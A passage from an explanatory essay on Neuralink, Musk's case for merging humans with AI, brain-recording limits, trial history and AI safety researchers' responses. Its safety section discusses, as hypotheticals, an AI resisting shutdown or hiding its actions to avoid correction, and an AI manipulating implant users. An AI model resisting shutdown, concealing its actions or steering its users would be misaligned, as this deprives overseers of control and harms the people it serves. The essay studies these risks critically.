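| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | About 1,200 | 2098 |

By the same 2024 estimate, imaging has grown much faster, doubling every 1.6 years, which is close to the pace of computer chips. But it requires a clear view of the neurons, which the human skull blocks. Urai, Doiron and colleagues note in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) that scientists have recorded whole brains this way only in small, transparent animals such as young zebrafish.

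The slowest curve predicts recordings from 1,200 neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 channels, but the number of channels is not the number of neurons recorded, and neighbouring electrodes may pick up the same cell, as Musacchio explains. The first BrainGate volunteer's implant averaged 27 distinguishable signals from 96 channels, and at that rate 1,024 channels would yield about 290. At roughly one neuron per channel, the assumption in the 2020 critique, they would yield about 1,000. Both figures are below the curve's prediction. The comparison is a little unfair to Neuralink, because the curves follow the best recordings in any animal, and a device that has to stay in a person for years will tend to lag behind them.

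Precision Neuroscience has put more electrodes on a human brain at once than Neuralink has. In May 2024 surgeons laid four of its sheets, with 4,096 electrodes in total, on a patient's cortex. The most used in a person by 2017 was a couple of hundred, so the record had doubled about every 20 months, almost as fast as transistor counts. However, the sheets stayed in place for only one operation, and they lay on the brain's surface, where electrodes are poor at picking out single cells. Engineers can add channels quickly when the device doesn't have to pierce the brain or stay in it for long.

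In 2020 Musk said he wanted to increase the number of channels in Neuralink's implant by a factor of 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. Six years later, the implant in the company's trials still has 1,024.

More neurons may also bring smaller gains than their number suggests. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict when one neuron would fire from the activity of the others they were recording. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, N:

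accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(N)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the recording. Under this rule, each doubling of neurons improves accuracy by the same amount, so going from 500 to 1,000 helps as much as going from 500,000 to a million. A 2,000-fold increase brings only about eleven such improvements. The rule comes from recordings that captured a tiny fraction of the relevant cells, and it describes how predictable a neuron is, not how much a person can communicate. But if decoding follows a similar pattern, raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would take a far larger increase in recorded neurons, and premise 5 would be even harder to satisfy than the dates in the table suggest.

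### The two forecasts

Musk's first forecast was due around April 2021. That month, Neuralink released a video of a monkey playing the video game *Pong* with an implant. The company first operated on a person in January 2024, more than three years after the end-of-2020 target it had set in 2019. In November 2026 it still had nothing on the market. It had also changed the condition it meant to treat first, from brain injuries such as strokes to paralysis from spinal cord damage and ALS. The forecast was wrong by more than five years, although Musk had presented it as an aim rather than a promise.

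Also in April 2021, the neuroethicist Anna Wexler published an essay, *A skeptic’s take on Neuralink and other consumer neurotech*, on the health news site STAT. She doubted that forecasts from Neuralink, Kernel and Facebook would come true anytime soon, and complained that the companies streamed optimistic demonstrations while publishing little data (Wexler, 2021).

Neuralink will almost certainly also miss the second forecast, which covers 2025 to 2027 and is for people with no disability. A few months remain, but the company is only starting its pivotal trial in people with ALS. Regulators did slow Neuralink down, as Musk had warned they might, but Neuralink didn't apply to the FDA for permission to test the implant in people until 2022, after the first deadline had passed.

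Neuralink hasn't been slow by the standards of medical devices. In 2017 MIT Technology Review cited NeuroPace, which makes an implant to stop epileptic seizures. The company started in 1997 and won approval 16 years later, in 2013, for a serious illness for which surgeons often operate on the brain. Neuralink would match that pace if it won approval in 2032.

The magazine was right to doubt the dates, which still look unreasonable. It was somewhat too pessimistic about the hardware. It described most technology for safely recording more than a hundred neurons at once as still at the blueprint stage, but seven years later Arbaugh had 1,024 electrodes in his brain, though they did not all stay there for long.

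The people Urban interviewed disagreed widely about the timing. One neuroscientist expected Urban to have a whole-brain interface in his lifetime. Naam thought it might be 50 years, or 2067, before people started getting implants for reasons other than disability, and that mass adoption would take longer. "I hope I'm wrong," he said. Novella thought 2100 was a reasonable estimate for a computer built into the skull with fine electrodes reaching into the brain.

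## What did AI safety researchers make of the plan?

AI safety researchers wrote little about Neuralink. Most of it is short passages in books about AI risk, blog posts, and discussions on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that many people in the field read. Some of the most relevant arguments come from work that doesn't mention the company. The arguments concern the premises that are more about AI than about the brain: that a closer AI is safer (premise 3), that the AI would feel like part of its user and billions of users would keep power spread out (premise 6), and that all this can happen in time (premise 7).

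Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed merging for about two pages of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a chapter on responses to AI risk, among the suggestions that begin "can't we just". He was more hopeful about the engineering than many neuroscientists were. Like Sabes, he thought it could succeed before anyone understood the brain's codes. The brain had done most of the adapting when people learned to use robot arms and cochlear implants, and he thought it might adapt in the same way to extra memory or links to other brains.

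He doubted that anyone should want this future. If people need surgery just to survive their own technology, he wrote, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line." That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that merging would fail. Musk himself had told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build superintelligence, and someone who thinks people are already making that mistake can still want a fallback.

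Russell had a different fallback. In 2018 his research centre held a workshop on what people would do if they knew superintelligence would arrive within ten years. He said he would persuade developers to build an "Oracle AI", which answers questions but can't act in the world, and use the decade to make it as safe as possible.

### Would a closer AI have better aims?

Musk thought AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. Russell traced the danger to the way engineers design AI. They give a machine a fixed objective, but they can't write one that covers everything people care about. In his example, a passenger tells a literal-minded self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it swerves through traffic and brakes as hard as it can. Like Bostrom, Russell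 expected a capable machine to stop people from switching it off, whatever its objective, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He repeated the point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on the book, to answer researchers who thought AI would be safe as long as nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

This holds however close the machine is to its user. With an implant, the passenger could give the car the address sooner, but the car would still pursue whatever objective it had. *Human Compatible* treats a merger as an extreme case of people and machines working in teams. Russell liked the idea of such teams but pointed out that a team fails if its members' objectives conflict, so the AI at the other end of the link would still have to be aligned.

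Premise 3 can still hold in a weaker form, which is that a fast link might help people correct a wrong objective sooner. Russell's passenger gets into trouble because the car can't tell what she left out, and a car that registered her alarm at once could slow down before it reached 180. This works as long as the machine accepts correction. If it is clever enough to see that correction would stop it from reaching its goal, it has a reason to hide what it is doing, and a fast link won't help a user who doesn't know anything is wrong.

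A bolder defence is to give the machine no objective of its own. Engineers would build a system that only solves problems and connect it to a person, whose brain would supply all the goals. Nobody would have to write down human values, because the user would already have them. This is close to what Musk had in mind when he compared AI to the cortex, and it is the best case for the idea that merging could make AI safer. But a complicated plan involves thousands of small choices. If people can express only about ten bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, the machine has to settle most of those choices by some rule of its own, and somebody has to design that rule. And if engineers did know how to build a powerful problem-solver with no aims of its own, it should also be safe without being connected to a brain.

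Musk's comparison with the brain has another weakness. The cortex and the limbic system develop together in one body and die with it, while the AI that Urban described would run in the cloud and could outlast its user. Even within one brain, the cortex doesn't always serve the limbic system, as when people go on hunger strike.

### Influence in both directions

Influence through a link between a person and an AI can run in both directions. Russell's *Human Compatible* says people's behavior can be changed by altering their circumstances, for instance by paying or threatening them, or by altering what they want and expect. The second is much easier for a machine that spends hours a day with them and controls much of what they see. Russell thought social media algorithms already did this, though they have no concept of people. A more capable machine assigned to reduce energy use might persuade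 people to have fewer children.

An implant could keep the AI in constant contact with its user and let it observe how the user reacts to everything. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Russell quotes alongside Musk, expects that by the late 2030s or the 2040s the non-biological part of people's thinking will be able to model and fully understand the biological part. Kurzweil presents this as good news, but a system that can predict everything a person will think is also well placed to steer them.

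A user's flash of unease might warn an AI to stop, but the AI could also learn from it which descriptions of a plan upset the user. If its objective were to keep the unease low, it could change the plan, but learning to describe the same plan more soothingly might be easier. Russell had a similar worry about machines that aim for higher scores on surveys of their users' happiness.

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes building fiduciary duties into AI models that interpret brain signals, and backing them up with legislation, oversight bodies and changes to how companies are run. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to act in another person's interest. This approach could work well against a company that sells its customers' brain data, because a court can punish a company. It would do less about a superintelligent AI, because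 making such a system actually loyal to its user, and not just apparently so, would still require solving the alignment problem.

The risk of an AI manipulating people through their implants is mostly hypothetical for now. No implant can yet put an idea into someone's mind, so an AI would have to influence a Neuralink user through a screen or speaker, as it would anyone else. People without implants can also be manipulated, and a person with an AI that acts in their interest might be better at noticing it.

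### Can the pair keep up?

*AI as IA* (2025), a philosophical review of using AI to enhance people, treats Musk's reasoning that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it as the standard argument in the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, reject that argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they call the project of keeping up "doomed" and ask what good it would do a person to download experiences and control ten computers by thought if an AI does the same "ten thousand times faster, while controlling a million computers at once".

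Some simple arithmetic shows why adding a person may not help. Suppose an AI takes a hundredth of a second to make a decision, and its human partner takes a full second to check one. The AI alone makes 100 decisions a second. The speed of the pair depends on how many of them the person checks:

decisions per second = 1 ÷ (0.01 + share checked × 1)

| Share of decisions the person checks | Decisions per second | Speed compared with the AI alone |
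|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 91% |
| None | 100 | 100% |

To stay within a tenth of the AI's speed, the person has to leave about 999 in 1,000 decisions unchecked. An owner competing with rivals would be tempted to check even fewer. The table's figures are invented and include only the delay from checking, not any benefit. If the person catches serious mistakes, the slower pair could still win.

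*We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post in favour of enhancing people, draws on the idea of "cyborg periods". In each kind of work, people are better than AI at first, then a person with an AI beats an AI alone during the cyborg period, and after that the AI does best by itself. Chess has been through all three stages. In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could beat the strongest programs playing alone, but a human partner now adds little or nothing. If most work goes the same way, merging would let people keep up for a while, and its value would depend on what they did with the time. The post identifies the slowness of brain tissue compared with silicon as the main obstacle to a physical upgrade.

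Defenders of enhancement have tried to get around the brain's limits. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) compares replacing parts of the brain with adding to it, either through an interface or with brain tissue grown from stem cells. It favours adding, because an add-on is less affected by the brain's limits and so easier to scale up. That is probably true, but it concedes much of the objection, because the brain contributes less when the add-on depends on it less.

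Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* bases its case for merging more on understanding than on speed. It argues that strict limits on technology would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably accept the risks instead. It says they will then need new technologies, including a closer fusion with machines, to keep a collective grasp on the world. This aim is more modest than Musk's, and the speed gap between people and machines is a weaker objection to it, because a person can understand what a faster system is doing without matching its pace, much as a board can oversee a company. That understanding still depends on the system reporting honestly on what it is doing.

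### A billion Supermen

Merging also wouldn't stop anyone from building an AI that isn't merged with a person. A single laboratory could release a separate AI with its own aims, and companies would have a commercial reason to do so if human-AI pairs are slower. Premise 6 therefore holds only if there is a ban on unmerged AI, which nobody could enforce if premise 1 is true, or if the pairs could defend themselves against it.

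Urban chose the second. He argued in Wait But Why that people would be less vulnerable if millions of them each controlled a small piece of the world's AI, because they could think with it, understand it from the inside and use it for defence. He also thought the world's AI would then have such varied goals that people would be less likely to lose control of all of it at once. Musk shared this hope. Axios reported in 2018 that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form.

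But some of the people with that power would want to do harm. If a billion people had it and one in a million wanted to kill as many others as possible, there would be a thousand such people. Bostrom described a general version of this worry in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which isn't about brain implants. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asked what would happen if one of them was a technology that let almost anybody cause mass destruction. He thought civilisation would probably not survive such a technology without far more effective policing and global governance than it has.

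Whether Urban or Bostrom is right depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Many well-equipped defenders might do very well against fraud or hacking, since they can share a fix after the first attack, but an engineered virus might kill millions of people before anyone could respond. Musk's comparison assumes that one Superman can always stop another, which nobody can know about technology that doesn't exist yet. Still, he had good reason to fear a monopoly, because a ruler with sole control of superintelligence could also do permanent damage and would face no opposition.

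### Would the AI be you?

Musk's phrase "it's you" needs to mean more than that the AI is always with its user. In *Artificial You* (2019) and in newspaper articles that answered Musk directly, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person who tries to merge with AI may not survive. If people are essentially their brains, someone who replaces enough brain tissue with chips will die, even if the result behaves just as they did. Many enthusiasts for merging think instead that a person is a pattern of information that could continue in another material. Schneider replies that they need to explain how much a pattern can change before it becomes a different person, since an upgrade to superintelligence would change it enormously. She also points out that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness.

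Schneider's argument about survival is strongest against replacing the brain, which Musk didn't propose. He wanted to add a third layer and keep the existing two. The argument hardly applies to someone with a Neuralink implant, who has lost almost none of their brain. It applies more to the later stages that Kurzweil expects, when most thinking would take place outside the biological brain.

Musk could find support in "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it contains. By that standard,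 a phone is almost part of its owner's mind, and an implant would meet the standard more fully.

But Otto's notebook differs from an AI because he wrote its contents himself. Clark and Chalmers considered adding a condition that the person must have consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which a new answer from an AI would fail. Otto's trust in his notebook also makes him easy to deceive, since anyone who got hold of it could change what he believes. If an AI's suggestions felt like the user's own thoughts, the user would be less likely to question them. The idea that "It's you", which was meant to be reassuring, could therefore make manipulation harder to notice.

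Some people with implants come to see the device as part of themselves. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues interviewed six people from an Australian trial of an implant that warned of epileptic seizures. They reported in a 2019 paper that such devices could increase a person's sense of self and control, but could also cause severe distress, a feeling of lost control and a break in identity. One participant, Rita Leggett, felt that she and the device had become one. Surgeons removed it against her wishes after the company that made it ran out of money.

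Leggett's experience supports Musk's prediction about how a close link might feel. But her implant only estimated the risk of a seizure. It had no plans and could not disagree with her. If a device that simple can feel like part of a person, the feeling is poor evidence that a much more capable device shares the person's interests. Her case also raises a practical problem, since someone else may own and maintain a device that feels like part of the person using it.

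The psychological risks might be greater with a link that carries thoughts. The LessWrong post *telepathy is algorithmically easy* names psychosis and dissociation, a sense of being cut off from oneself, as the main dangers. Its author is enthusiastic about linking brains but expects that mixing one person's thoughts with another's could disrupt their sense of who they are.

### How much time is left?

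Musk's condition was that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of interfaces that merge people with it. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters thought superintelligence could be very close. The AI Futures Project, the research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published new estimates on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

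Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them with the shortest timelines had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. When they extended recent trends in several simple ways, they got dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

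The forecast had moved so much in three months that it could move again. The group also warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Others had reached similar views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

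Brain implants are nowhere near ready for any of these dates. In 2024 Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the link might reach a megabit, or a million bits, per second in five years. By 2026 the best cursor scores were just over 10 bits per second. Getting from there to a megabit takes about 17 doublings:

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 16.6

With less than three years to go, the speed would have to double about every two months. The best reported score had risen from 8 to a little over 10 in roughly two years.

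Premise 7 is therefore very hard to defend if the short forecasts are even roughly right. Superintelligence in 2030 would arrive before interfaces for healthy people had been through any long-term trial, let alone reached billions of users. If it arrives in the second half of the century, as the sceptics expect, there could be enough time, but there would also be less reason to hurry.

AI might also speed up the work on implants, since a system better than top experts at almost everything could presumably design better electrodes and decoders. Musk allowed for interfaces that came slightly after superintelligence. But surgeons would still need time to operate on large numbers of people, and some damage from implants takes years to show. People would also be relying on an AI they hadn't yet merged with to design the device meant to protect them from it.

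Lifland and colleagues instead recommend that companies pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally across the whole industry, and that governments follow with an international agreement. Musk had turned to merging partly because he had given up on slowing AI down, but on these forecasts merging would itself require a slowdown.

### Smarter people without a merger

The AI safety researchers keenest on enhancing people mostly accept that somebody has to delay AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't keep up with superintelligence, but they do want humanity to augment itself, because smarter people might find a way to avoid the danger. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on their book's website, they explain why they would rather give the alignment problem to more capable humans than to AI. They argue that the best human researchers are struggling with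 alignment, so an AI able to solve it would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could reliably check whether its proposals were safe.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment and now promotes research on genetic enhancement, makes a more general case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He uses Bostrom's "reversal test" to argue that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably help. The argument has an obvious gap, because smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. If they did so faster than they learned to control it, the present level could be safer than a slightly higher one. Benson-Tilsen discussed the ways that enhancement could do harm in a second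 post, in January 2026.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) dismisses brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". The paper looks for ways to produce people seven standard deviations above the average in ability, which it puts at about one person in a trillion, so nobody like that has probably ever lived. It argues that programmers don't know how to write software that would turn a brain's signals into anything useful for hard, creative thinking, so a faster connection to a computer alone wouldn't help with that kind of thinking.

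Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons already arrange themselves usefully when joined. About half of the human brain is white matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth in rodents. This suggests long-range connections matter a lot for intelligence, and electronics could add more of them. But he estimates that a major effect would take more than a million connections, while existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 and tend to kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might need about a hundred times fewer connections, which would make it feasible much sooner, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at the philosophical problems he cares about. These are rough guesses, and he labels the numbers in his summary table as made up.

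*telepathy is algorithmically easy* is more optimistic about linked brains. It gives about a 30 percent chance that, if the hardware existed, ten people with such implants could carry out a "pivotal act", one that decisively removes the danger from AI. Relying on such a small group would avoid the need to operate on billions of people, but it would also create the kind of small, powerful elite that Musk wanted to prevent.

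Benson-Tilsen prefers to choose or edit genes before birth, which Musk rejected as "just too slow". He admits that the children would have to grow up, but wrote in 2024 that there was probably time. He added that delaying AI is only useful if people have some way out to work towards during the delay. On the November 2026 forecasts, a child born now won't have time to finish primary school, so his plan depends on a long pause even more than Musk's does.

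### Learning from brain recordings

Implants could help with AI safety without making anyone more intelligent. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends developing high-bandwidth interfaces and making large-scale recordings of animals and people during rich, natural behavior. The aim is to learn how brains produce robust and reasonably safe intelligence, then apply those lessons to AI design. The review describes many of its proposals as speculative and dependent on major advances in both neuroscience and AI.

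The idea fits well with Russell's approach to alignment in *Human Compatible*, where he argues that machines should start out uncertain about what people want. Brain recordings could give machines more evidence to learn from, for example by showing that a person hesitated before agreeing to something. But they wouldn't establish what the person would want after thinking it over, and a brain signal can be as hard to interpret as a remark.

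*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes minds that work very much like a human brain as a solution to AI safety, and lists brain implants among the ways to create them. Connecting a person to an ordinary AI through an implant wouldn't obviously produce such a mind, because the AI would still work quite differently from a brain.

Better brain recordings could also bring superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that if neuroscientists began to work out how the brain stores information, AI researchers might copy its methods before biologists fully understood them. The added danger would be small if AI reaches superintelligence in the next few years without much help from neuroscience. Recording studies also need far fewer people than a merger does, and the volunteers could include patients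 who already have implants for medical reasons.

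## How did Neuralink's stated aims move toward medicine?

By the end of November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials, which recruit people who are paralysed or can barely speak. They had reason to volunteer without any argument about superintelligence. Little on the company's recruitment pages suggests that Musk founded it out of fear of AI. He kept talking about AI in public, but what he said about it changed over the years.

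### "To connect humans and computers"

In August 2017, four months after Urban's essay came out, Fortune (2017) found little on Neuralink's website beyond job advertisements and one line about building brain-machine interfaces "to connect humans and computers". The line mentioned neither disease nor AI, so it could be read as describing either medicine or science fiction. The press had mostly read it as science fiction. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017) repeated The Wall Street Journal's report that the electrodes might one day "upload and download thoughts".

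BioEdge's *Would you plug your brain into the internet?* quotes Musk as saying in 2017, "The first use of the technology will be to repair brain injuries." He gave strokes as an example. In a television interview with Axios in November 2018, he described the long-term goal as symbiosis with AI.

At Neuralink's launch event in San Francisco in July 2019, Musk talked about people and machines working in "symbiosis", TechSpot reported. But the white paper that he and the company published that month opens with the promise of brain-machine interfaces for "the restoration of sensory and motor function and the treatment of neurological disorders", and its abstract does not mention AI.

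Musk had told Urban that people needed more bandwidth so that AI would not leave them behind. The paper still called for high bandwidth, but to make implants work better for patients. It said that doctors had not widely adopted brain implants, partly because the devices had too few channels. Both aims called for the same threads, chip and robot, so the company could switch between them without changing its laboratory work.

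The difference may have reflected the audience more than any change of mind. The paper was published in a medical journal that October, and scientific papers rarely begin by discussing the fate of humanity. At the pig demonstration in August 2020, Musk again presented both aims, saying that the device could eventually treat neurological conditions and let people merge with AI.

Neuralink's announcements became more medical over the next year. In its summary of an April 2021 video of a monkey playing *Pong*, the company said it was developing an interface "to enable people with paralysis" to operate computers and phones. When it raised $205 million that July, it gave its purpose as "to treat brain related ailments", the most purely medical of all its descriptions of itself.

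### Refusal in 2022, approval in 2023

According to Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk’s bid to test brain chips in humans*, Musk predicted at least four times from 2019 onwards that human trials would begin soon. Neuralink did not ask the FDA for permission until early 2022, and the agency refused. Seven current and former employees told Reuters about the decision, which Neuralink had not made public. They said the agency had listed dozens of problems to fix first. Its concerns included the lithium battery, whether the tiny wires might migrate to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue.

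Safe removal would matter even more to healthy users than to patients. Someone who got an early implant to keep up with AI would want a better one every few years, and each upgrade would mean another operation. At the 2020 demonstration, Musk had presented a pig called Dorothy as being just as healthy as other pigs after surgeons removed her implant, but the FDA evidently wanted more evidence that removal was safe.

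Neuralink's treatment of animals was also causing a scandal. Its experiments killed at least 1,500 animals between 2018 and 2022, and employees told reporters that Musk's demands for speed had led to needless deaths. Musk denied any abuse. In July 2023, the US Department of Agriculture said its inspectors had found no violations except one that the company had reported itself, but the department's inspector general was conducting a separate investigation.

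The FDA approved Neuralink's first human trial in May 2023 through an investigational device exemption, which allows a company to test an unapproved device in people. Neuralink had disclosed almost nothing about the study, but Levy reports in *Elon Musk's brain chip startup wins FDA approval for human trials* that the agency confirmed the approval. Neuralink called it a first step towards technology that would "help many people". The company began recruiting that September.

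### The first thirty patients

Surgeons implanted the first device in Arbaugh in January 2024. Musk announced that the product was called Telepathy and that its first users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs. He then described his goal for it in a post on X, quoted in Fortune (2024): "Imagine if Stephen Hawking could communicate faster than a speed typist or auctioneer." Hawking, a physicist with ALS, spoke very slowly through a computer in his last decades. A device that let him communicate faster than an auctioneer would have done more than restore ordinary speech, so Musk's medical goal for Telepathy already included some enhancement.

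The number of participants grew slowly at first and then much faster:

| Date | Participants | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 | First operation, in Phoenix |
| August 2024 | 2 | Musk hopes for 10 by the end of the year |
| February 2025 | 3 | Neuralink has permission for a trial in Canada |
| June 2025 | 5 | Trials under way in three countries |
| September 2025 | 12 | A British trial, launched in July, has joined them |
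| January 2026 | 21 | Two years since the first operation |
| November 2026 | More than 30 | The FDA clears a pivotal trial |

Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 that he hoped a total of ten people would receive Neuralink implants that year, depending on regulators. Fewer than a third of that number did. The company implanted its device in many more people in 2025, and Reuters reported that it wanted the larger group partly to learn how participants differed, so that it could improve the hardware and the surgery.

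Neuralink also began working on more conditions. Its CONVOY study tests whether people can use the implant to move a robotic arm, and its VOICE study tests whether the implant can restore speech. A second product, Blindsight, is meant to send pictures from a camera straight to the visual cortex of people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. It would be Neuralink's first device for putting information into the brain, which a merger with AI would also require. In May 2026 the company expected to try Blindsight in a patient by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. As of early December, the company's list of announcements did not include a Blindsight operation.

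On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS. The company called it the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, and within days was inviting people to apply on its website. It had not said how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, warns that this clearance is not approval of the implant. It only allows Neuralink to test the device on more people. If the results are good, the company can include them in an application to sell the device, which the FDA could still reject.

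A successful trial would also say little about whether healthy people should have the operation. Suppose that a particular complication, such as a serious bleed, never occurs among a group of patients. It may still be a real risk that the group was too small to reveal. Statisticians use a simple rule for the highest rate that such a result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

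highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients

With no bleeds among 30 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. Someone who cannot move or speak might accept that risk, but hardly anyone would accept it for a faster way to use a computer. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 patients without a bleed.

Musk seems to understand this well. He told Fridman that any new device carries some unavoidable risk, so it should go first to the people with the most to gain. He said that perhaps once thousands of people had used it for years with minimal risk, the company could "aim for augmentation". As of November 2026, the company had about one percent of 3,000 patients, a low reading of "thousands".

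### What Musk went on saying

In the same interview, Musk said Neuralink's "long-term aspiration" was to improve "the AI human symbiosis" by raising the bandwidth between humans and AI. Premise 4 was still central to his case seven years after his conversations with Urban. He said that for an AI able to communicate at trillions of bits per second, talking to a human who managed only a few would be "like talking to a tree".

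Musk described the danger of AI very differently in 2024 than in 2017. In 2017 he said that a separate AI was more likely to turn on people. In 2024 he asked Fridman to consider "the most benign scenario", in which the AI merely gets bored while it waits for someone to finish a sentence. That is a much weaker reason than extinction to put electrodes in a healthy brain. He may still have worried about worse scenarios, since even a benign one was enough to make his point.

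Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk suggested that people might serve as "a source of will". He returned to his comparison with the cortex and the limbic system, and said that a benign AI might try to keep people happy. He also mentioned xAI, the AI company he had since started, whose mission was to understand the universe, and hoped that the AI would share that interest. Such an AI would have its own aim, which its makers would have to get right, whereas Musk had once wanted a merger so that the AI would not have separate aims.

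Musk said Neuralink's first several years were "really just solving basic neurological damage", which he compared with learning the alphabet before reading *The Lord of the Rings*. But he planned to try enhancing patients' abilities rather than wait for healthy customers. He wanted paralysed patients to communicate faster than other people do, and said of the surgery, "While we're in there, why not?" He thought blind patients might eventually see better than people with normal eyes, including in infrared and ultraviolet.

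Making patients more capable than healthy people blurs the line between restoration and enhancement, but it is also a clever way to get evidence of a large benefit without first operating on healthy people. If a patient with ALS had the surgery to talk again and then communicated five times faster than a healthy person, Neuralink would have that evidence. As of late 2026, no patient had come close to that speed.

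Musk later spoke mainly about expanding the use of implants and about medical results he likened to miracles. In June 2025, according to Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025), he compared the hardware's effect on the brain to the move from a 56-kilobit modem to broadband, and the company presented plans for thousands and eventually millions of implants. On 31 December 2025, he wrote that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. At a conference in Tel Aviv in May 2026, he described restoring sight and movement as "Jesus-level technologies".

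There was some progress on the surgery. In June 2026 the company reported its first operation in which the threads went straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so that surgeons didn't need to cut it open. But the number of participants rose by only about half between January and November, so whatever Neuralink was producing in high volume, it was not putting it into many people. The way from there to a million users is long:

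log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 30) ≈ 15 doublings

From February 2025 to November 2026, the number of participants doubled about every six months. At that pace, 15 more doublings would take about eight years. At the slower pace of 2026, 15 doublings would take more than twenty years. Neither figure is a forecast, because regulators control how many people can join a trial, and an approved product could spread much faster. Even a million users would be far short of the billions that premise 6 requires.

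### Medicine as the first stage

One explanation for this apparent shift is that Neuralink's aims never changed. Urban's essay described a company that would start by treating brain injuries and later turn to healthy people. Fortune (2023) observed that although Musk talked about learning languages and sharing thoughts by implant, he had "consistently said" that treating brain injuries would come first.

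The company's mission statement has the same two stages. Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement*, for the first human trial, carried a version in which Neuralink wants to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs "in the near term" and to "unlock human potential in the long term". On Neuralink's website in November 2025, the two stages had become "today" and "tomorrow". The same page asked for volunteers with quadriplegia under the words "Redefining the boundaries of human capabilities requires pioneers", which a hospital would be unlikely to use when recruiting for a drug trial.

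The order of the stages has therefore stayed the same, but the first has lasted far longer than Musk expected in 2017. The company's staff have done only medical work, so plans for the later stages have had little chance to affect it.

It is also hard to tell whether Neuralink has put off merging with AI or given it up, because it would have done nearly the same things so far in either case. In October 2026 its engineers described training decoders on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. The decoders then worked for weeks without recalibration, and one set a company record of 11.32 bits per second. A patient at home needs a decoder like that, and so would anyone who wanted a permanent link to an AI.

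Neuralink's plans for people who aren't ill are better evidence that its aims still go beyond medicine than Musk's talk of millions of implants, which could all be for patients, since millions of people are blind or paralysed. Seo, the company's president, told an audience in Seoul in 2025 that in about three to four years "someone who's otherwise healthy" would get a Neuralink. IBTimes UK reported in May 2026 that the company was working towards 2030. Seo's date may well slip, as Neuralink's dates usually have, but he would have had no reason to give one if the company had quietly settled for medicine.

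### Pressure from regulators and investors

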